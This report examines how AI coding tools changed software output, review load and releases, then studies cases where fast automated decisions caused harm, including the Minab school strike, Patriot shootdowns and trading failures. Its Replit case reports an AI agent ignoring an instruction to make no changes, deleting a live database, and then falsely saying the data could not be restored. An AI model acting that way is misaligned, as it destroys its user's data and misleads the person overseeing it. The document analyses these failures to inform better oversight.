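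AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, their estimates of the increase range from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the method, and the lowest could be due to chance.

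The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. But AI tends to write wordy code, so the extra lines are weak evidence of more useful work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The benefit also depended on the age of the code. Output rose by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's trial in early 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers on mature projects. Managers' output rose most, by 86 per cent, perhaps because they had written little code before.

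### How the company kept up with review

The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

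Falling shares can hide rising totals. The table applies those percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| How people reviewed the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, people commented on two-thirds more changes than before, so the company did not abandon careful review. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers can comment without reading carefully, or read every line without commenting, but the doubled workload makes the latter less likely.

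Completion times followed a similar pattern. He and colleagues report the time within which 90 per cent of merged changes were complete, counting from each change's first saved piece of work. This rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For changes on which a person had commented, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026, about 16 per cent longer than at the start. The company had shortened its overall cycle by sending a smaller share of changes through this slower review.

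He and colleagues estimate that AI-written changes also took 22 per cent longer than others to go from first saved work to completion, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. Most of the delay came after a reviewer had first responded. The time between first saving the work and submitting it was only about 3 per cent shorter, though this leaves out any time gained by using an agent before the first save. Developers may have given agents harder tasks, which would make the comparison unfair to AI. Poor code doesn't seem to be the main reason for the delay, because AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision than others.

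Many changes now bypassed human reviewers, but the available signs don't suggest a sudden fall in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

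Many problems could go undetected by these signs. Developers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the code. The records also leave out service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues consider roughly flat. But with 3.1 times as many pull requests, about five times as many went unmerged, and each may have taken up someone's time.

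The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. In April, that came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as in July. The $19 is probably much less than the cost of the engineer's time, but it doesn't include the cost of review.

The company would have met its target whether or not people had read the code. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. They also warn against treating this firm as typical. It put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so other companies should probably expect less. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

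### From written code to software people use

Merging a change benefits customers only if the company releases the software and they use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond merging, using the same data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers as the earlier comparison of lines of code with releases. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, then compared the two groups' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

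The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Stage of production | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
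| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by 30 per cent. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is 145 per cent, which is still almost five times the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort. Extra work is a poor substitute for that effort, since doubling the pile of unreviewed code doesn't give anyone more time to review it. With the values they estimated from the autocomplete data, the standard formula for such a stage is:

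output = (0.75 / input³ + 0.25 / effort³)^(−1/3)

Here input, human effort and output are multiples of their levels before AI, so all three start at 1. If a stage's input doubles while human effort stays the same, its output rises by 43 per cent. That output becomes the next stage's input, and the next two stages produce 25 and 17 per cent more than before AI. Even unlimited input would raise a single stage's output by only 59 per cent. If input and human effort both double, output doubles too.

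For autocomplete, the formula gives a rise of about 9 per cent in releases from a 228 per cent rise in lines of code, and the observed rise in releases was 10 per cent. The close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit these data. They describe the model as highly stylised and treat the estimates as suggestive.

The model is less accurate for agents. Agents that work alongside developers increased files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from lines of code alone. Demirer and colleagues think this is because such agents also help with the later stages. As software takes over more of these stages, more of the delay comes from the work people still do. At the company He and colleagues studied, writing code became faster and reviewers fell behind. After automated review took over some of the reviewing,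 people still had to decide what to release, and customers still had to find a use for it.

App store data give some idea of what happens at that last stage. Before AI agents became common, developers added roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, Google's store or the Chrome Web Store, judging by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two.

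Many of the additional apps found almost no audience. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. The number of apps reaching ten ratings may nevertheless have grown. If launches doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps would have reached that level, but they would have shared much the same total use.

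Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether people have only so much time to discover and use them. If the apps were worse, better testing and design could help. If users' attention is the limit, a firm that launches apps faster may gain customers only by taking them from other firms, and faster production by every firm would add little.

Demirer and colleagues also differ from He and colleagues on why the benefit of AI grew over time. At the software company, the gain rose from about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI to a doubling after about nine months. He and colleagues associate this rise with accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the AI models. They also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found as large an effect as for the real releases.

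Demirer and colleagues favour better models over practice as the explanation. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, gains levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply after a third, Opus 4.5, arrived. Practice could still have contributed, since these developers had gained several months' experience by then. A firm that delays adopting agents may catch up quickly if better models produce most of the benefit, but it will fall behind if practice does.

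### What managers report

The consultancy McKinsey surveys people in many industries, which gives a broader but much less precise picture. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

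Companies have not reported a matching rise in profits. In 2026, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had made any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, compared with 39 per cent the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The financial benefit could have grown even though the share of respondents reporting one stayed flat. A firm where AI added 1 per cent to earnings last year and 4 per cent this year counts the same in both surveys. However, the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of earnings and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6 per cent. Firms that recently expanded their use of agents may need more time before the results appear in their accounts.

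The answers are opinions, and about 72 per cent of the respondents who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. Half of all respondents said AI helped them make better decisions, but they may be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much time AI saved them. Managers' forecasts also proved unreliable. In 2025, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had.

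McKinsey advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, and even the flat profit figure gives companies a reason to pay for advice. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the evidence from software, where speeding up one stage moved the delay to the next. But the successful group had only 92 members, and well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at making money. The same doubt applies to the older studies of firms that decide quickly.

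The published results also don't include any measure of how long decisions took, so they can't show whether the firms that profited from agents did so by making decisions faster or in some other way, such as by cutting costs.

About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, though 60 per cent expected their organisation to invest more in AI the following year. The software company's twentyfold rise in spending per developer suggests how quickly such costs can grow when nobody limits them.

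Some of the benefit may not show up easily in app stores or in answers to a general question about profit. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Such software never appears in an app store, and its value depends on whether it works as well as the product it replaced and on what it costs to maintain.

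## Case reports of fast decisions that went wrong

A company that doubles its output can still lose more from one bad decision than it gained from all the extra good ones. Such decisions are rare, so averages and surveys tend to hide them. Case reports can show where a mistake started, why nobody caught it and what stopped it.

An AI agent did the damage in only one of the cases that follow, the loss of a company's database in 2025. The others involve decision-support systems, automated weapons or trading programs that followed fixed rules. They are relevant to agents because people were supervising machines that worked faster than they did.

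### How a school became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on a school day with children inside. The site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone reports that the school was less than 100 yards from the base and that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to 2013–2016. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

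The evidence suggests that the United States carried out the attack on the school, though President Trump has said he doesn't think it did. Shalev notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) that no other country in the war fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that hit the school. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. NPR says it has confirmed that the inquiry preliminarily found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

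The Pentagon had not published the inquiry into the Iran school strike by 23 October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026) reports that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. The most detailed account therefore comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials.

In Bloomberg's account, as reported by The New Indian Express, the military's main intelligence database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. After negotiations with Iran collapsed in February 2026, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, which would normally have taken much longer. Hindustan Times reports that officials blamed the shortage of time on the administration's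 order for an overwhelming opening assault.

The staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, and had included the school's site among the first day's recommended targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site and remained confident that it was military. Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

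Separate sources support some of this account. The Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites an anonymous US official who said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets did not know about it. Wes Bryant, who used to work in a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, said cuts there had stopped updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike.

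Other important details come from Bloomberg's unnamed officials: that Maven recommended this site, that work on the list fell from hours to minutes, that the order for a large assault cut short the checks, and that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the school. These officials may know the inquiry well, but some may prefer to blame the software or the deadline instead of their own units. Readers can't check their claims against the inquiry until the Pentagon publishes it.

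### The dead and the UN finding

Sources differ slightly on the number of deaths. Airwars, a British group that documents civilian harm, spent months matching names to victims and identified 157 of the dead. It gives a range because others may be missing from its list. Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, but its figures match those of Minab's prosecutor, so its count may not be independent.

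| Source | Deaths | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | – |

The UN mission, an independent panel that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings in September 2026. Shalev and Hindustan Times quote the mission as finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes instead quotes a finding that the crime was making a civilian object the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding. The finding is about whether the attack was lawful, so it doesn't settle whether old data, software or haste was the main cause.

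### Old data, Maven or too little time

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that the mistake was human. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. By this account, analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, and the error predated any use of Maven in the campaign.

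The officials cited by Bloomberg put more weight on how people used the software. They said some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software had failed.

Both sides could be right. If staff assumed that Maven checked the age of its data, but Palantir had never designed it to, then nobody was checking, even though the software worked as intended. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was faulty.

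Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg also described a process in which people decided. But all the reviewers seem to have relied on the same wrong label. Suppose five reviewers each miss a wrong label one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all trust the same database entry, they may all miss the error nearly as often as one reviewer would alone.

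### Would a slower process have caught the error?

A few more days might not have saved the school. The analyst's correction had failed to reach targeting staff for about seven years, and the February deadline does not explain most of that delay. Reviewers who trusted the label might have spent an extra day choosing better weapons or checking other targets.

Newer photographs might not have been enough either. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, which were visible by 2018. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or perhaps nobody looked for signs of a school at a site they believed was a base.

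A slower process with an independent check would have had a much better chance of catching the error. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally confirm targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare new images with old ones. It isn't clear whether anyone did so here. An internet search might also have caught the error, because Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

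Such checks need staff as well as time. If a specialist takes 30 minutes to search for civilian uses of a site (an invented figure), 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, which is five ten-hour days for ten specialists or fifty for one. The cut in the civilian-harm team could therefore have mattered as much as the deadline. With enough staff, planners could have struck the sites already checked and left the others for later in the week.

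Automatic checks could save some of that time. If Palantir's new tools flagged 10 per cent of 1,000 sites, the specialists would need 50 hours to review the flagged sites at the same pace. That would help only if the tools flagged the right sites.

The Associated Press found that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. With a corrected map, commanders who knew about the school could have removed it from the target list, but they would still have had to consider whether to strike nearby buildings on the base while children were in class.

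The evidence suggests that speed made people less likely to catch the error but didn't create it. Maven also helped staff prepare a very long target list in a short time. With slower tools, they might have had to start with fewer targets and might not have included the school's site. This is at best a reasonable guess, because an old base on a long-standing list could have been an early choice anyway.

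### Twenty seconds to approve a target

One Israeli intelligence officer has described a much shorter review, of about 20 seconds per target. He was one of six officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024. It covered Lavender, a system that Abraham said rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The officer who described the 20-second reviews said he mainly checked whether the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

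The Israeli army denied this account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would meet the army's rules and international law.

The army's statement describes what analysts are supposed to do, while the officer described what he did, so neither account fully rebuts the other. Neither side published records of how long reviews took. If the army keeps such records, they would be much better evidence than one officer's memory.

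The officer also said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 targets would take half an hour, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain why he looked at each one so briefly. Abraham's sources said the army had tested a sample of Lavender's results and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without studying the intelligence behind them. If so, giving reviewers more time would have changed little unless the army also told them to study that intelligence.

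At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 whom the system had wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the public doesn't know how many people on the list the army attacked or how often officers rejected a name.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

People reviewing a target list can often postpone a decision, but an air defence crew may have only seconds to respond to an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

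On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both of its crew. According to a summary of the investigation that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery had not received the Tornado's identification signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They also had no working link to their battalion's headquarters, which might have given them a wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

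The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. By firing quickly, the crew lost a chance to catch the mistake. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. The value of waiting depends on how likely the threat is to be real, and a crew trained to react quickly and trust the machine will tend to overestimate that likelihood.

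On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic missile track had appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. People may have intended to make the final decision to fire, but the system was set to fire automatically and did so as soon as the launchers were ready.

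### The stock-market crash of 2010

Official investigators could reconstruct two failures in financial markets in much finer detail because exchanges record every trade. The software in both cases followed fixed algorithms, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described the crash of 6 May 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The market was already falling at 2:32 in the afternoon, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, and the company had set no limit on price or time.

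High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers had appeared who would keep the contracts. With the program's sales set at 9 per cent of volume, a rise in volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500.

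The futures price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes and then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling for longer, partly because many firms' systems had paused or withdrawn from the market. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most shares had returned to sensible prices by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from the shares' earlier values.

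Speed was part of the cause. The program completed the sale in about 20 minutes. The same company had taken more than five hours over an earlier sale of similar size, using methods that took account of price and time. If it had sold as slowly in May, the market might well have absorbed the contracts. The sale wasn't the only influence on the crash. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

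Prices did not fall far enough that day to trigger the existing rules for halting the whole market. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and they later extended this to other shares. In 2013 they replaced the pauses with moving price limits that block trades too far from recent prices. They also lowered the fall that triggers the first market-wide halt from 10 per cent to 7 per cent.

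### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to an SEC order against the company, published in October 2013, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of Knight's eight servers in the days before but missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on this function, so orders reaching the eighth server activated it.

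The old function sent out small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed orders elsewhere in the code, so the function now kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. When the market opened at 9:30, the function began turning 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

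Before trading began that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The fault would have done little harm in a firm that sent orders by telephone, because a clerk would have noticed the first few strange orders. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a control that stopped trading after one minute, even before anyone had found the cause, might have saved most of the money. Knight had a position limit on the account that received these trades, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders.

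The trading halts introduced in 2010 gave Knight little protection. The pauses for individual shares applied only from 9:45, so they did not cover the first 15 minutes of trading. The price limits that replaced them in 2013 also apply at the opening. Both measures are designed to limit price swings, and a broker can lose a great deal across 154 stocks without moving most of them by 10 per cent. The SEC found that Knight had broken a separate rule requiring brokers to control the orders they send, and fined it $12 million.

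### An AI agent deletes a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He posted at the time that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

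The agent could both write a command and run it on the live database, so Lemkin had no chance to read the command before it ran. The agent was supposed to follow his instruction, but nothing in the system enforced it. A person with the same access could have made the same mistake, though a developer would probably have paused before deleting live data.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data from an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

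The main facts come from Lemkin's posts and Masad's response, and no outside body investigated. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence than the explanation it gave for deleting the data, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

### What speed did in each case

| Case | Where the error entered | What speed did | What stopped the harm |
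|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | A database entry that nobody had corrected | Left less chance to catch the error | Nothing before the strike |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | The system's wrong identifications | Left little chance to catch them | Not known |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The software's classification of the aircraft | Left about a minute to catch the error | Nothing before the launch |
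| Crash of 2010 | A sale with no limit on price or time | Caused part of the fall and multiplied it | A five-second automatic pause |
| Knight Capital | Old code on one server | Multiplied the losses | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| Replit | The agent's own commands | Removed the chance to catch the error | Recovery of an earlier version |

In most of these cases, someone working slowly could have made the same initial error. The 2010 crash is the clearest exception, because selling the same contracts over an afternoon would have been a different and probably safer decision. At Knight, speed determined the size of the loss. At Minab, slowing down the software would have helped little unless someone had used the time to check the database.

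The cases also differ in how easily a machine could detect that something was wrong. An exchange can program trading to halt when prices fall suddenly, without knowing the cause. Knight could have limited the number of orders. A strike on a school may look normal at every step if the school is listed as a base, so a simple limit on speed or volume would not detect the error. Checkers would need separate information about the site.

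Some of the business decisions could be reversed. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and Lemkin got his data back. Knight could close its positions but had to bear the loss. Nobody can reverse a missile strike after it lands, so the check has to come before approval or, with some weapons, during the flight.

Human involvement was not enough to prevent harm. Several groups of people reviewed the Minab target, and Knight's staff made their problem worse when they intervened. A person needs information that the machine doesn't have, enough time to use it, and a way to stop the action that still works under pressure.

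### Why these cases can't give an error rate

These cases became well known because something went badly wrong. The public has no comparable list of correct decisions or of mistakes caught in time. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 1,000 targets on the first day were wrong. If the school had been the only one, the error rate would have been 0.1 per cent, but some errors may never become public because no journalist or investigator can reach the site.

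As in the earlier model of errors, a fast system can have a lower error rate than a slow one and still cause more disasters, so comparing the number of disasters can give the wrong answer about which system has the higher error rate.

The Patriot shows how rare failures become likely when a system has many chances to fail. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries. It reasoned that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of misidentification could lead to a shootdown. Nobody recorded the actual number of observations, but if it was 2 million, two shootdowns would be a rate of one in a million.

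These cases also cannot show how often people would have made similar mistakes without the software. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon published details within a month. As with the strikes in Somalia, researchers would need a fair comparison with decisions made without the software, and records that include the targets reviewers rejected.

If Bloomberg's account is right, five kinds of reviewer approved the same wrong target at Minab. That one case is enough to show that adding another approval doesn't always make a process safe. An organisation would have to find out whether the new reviewer checks anything that the others have not.
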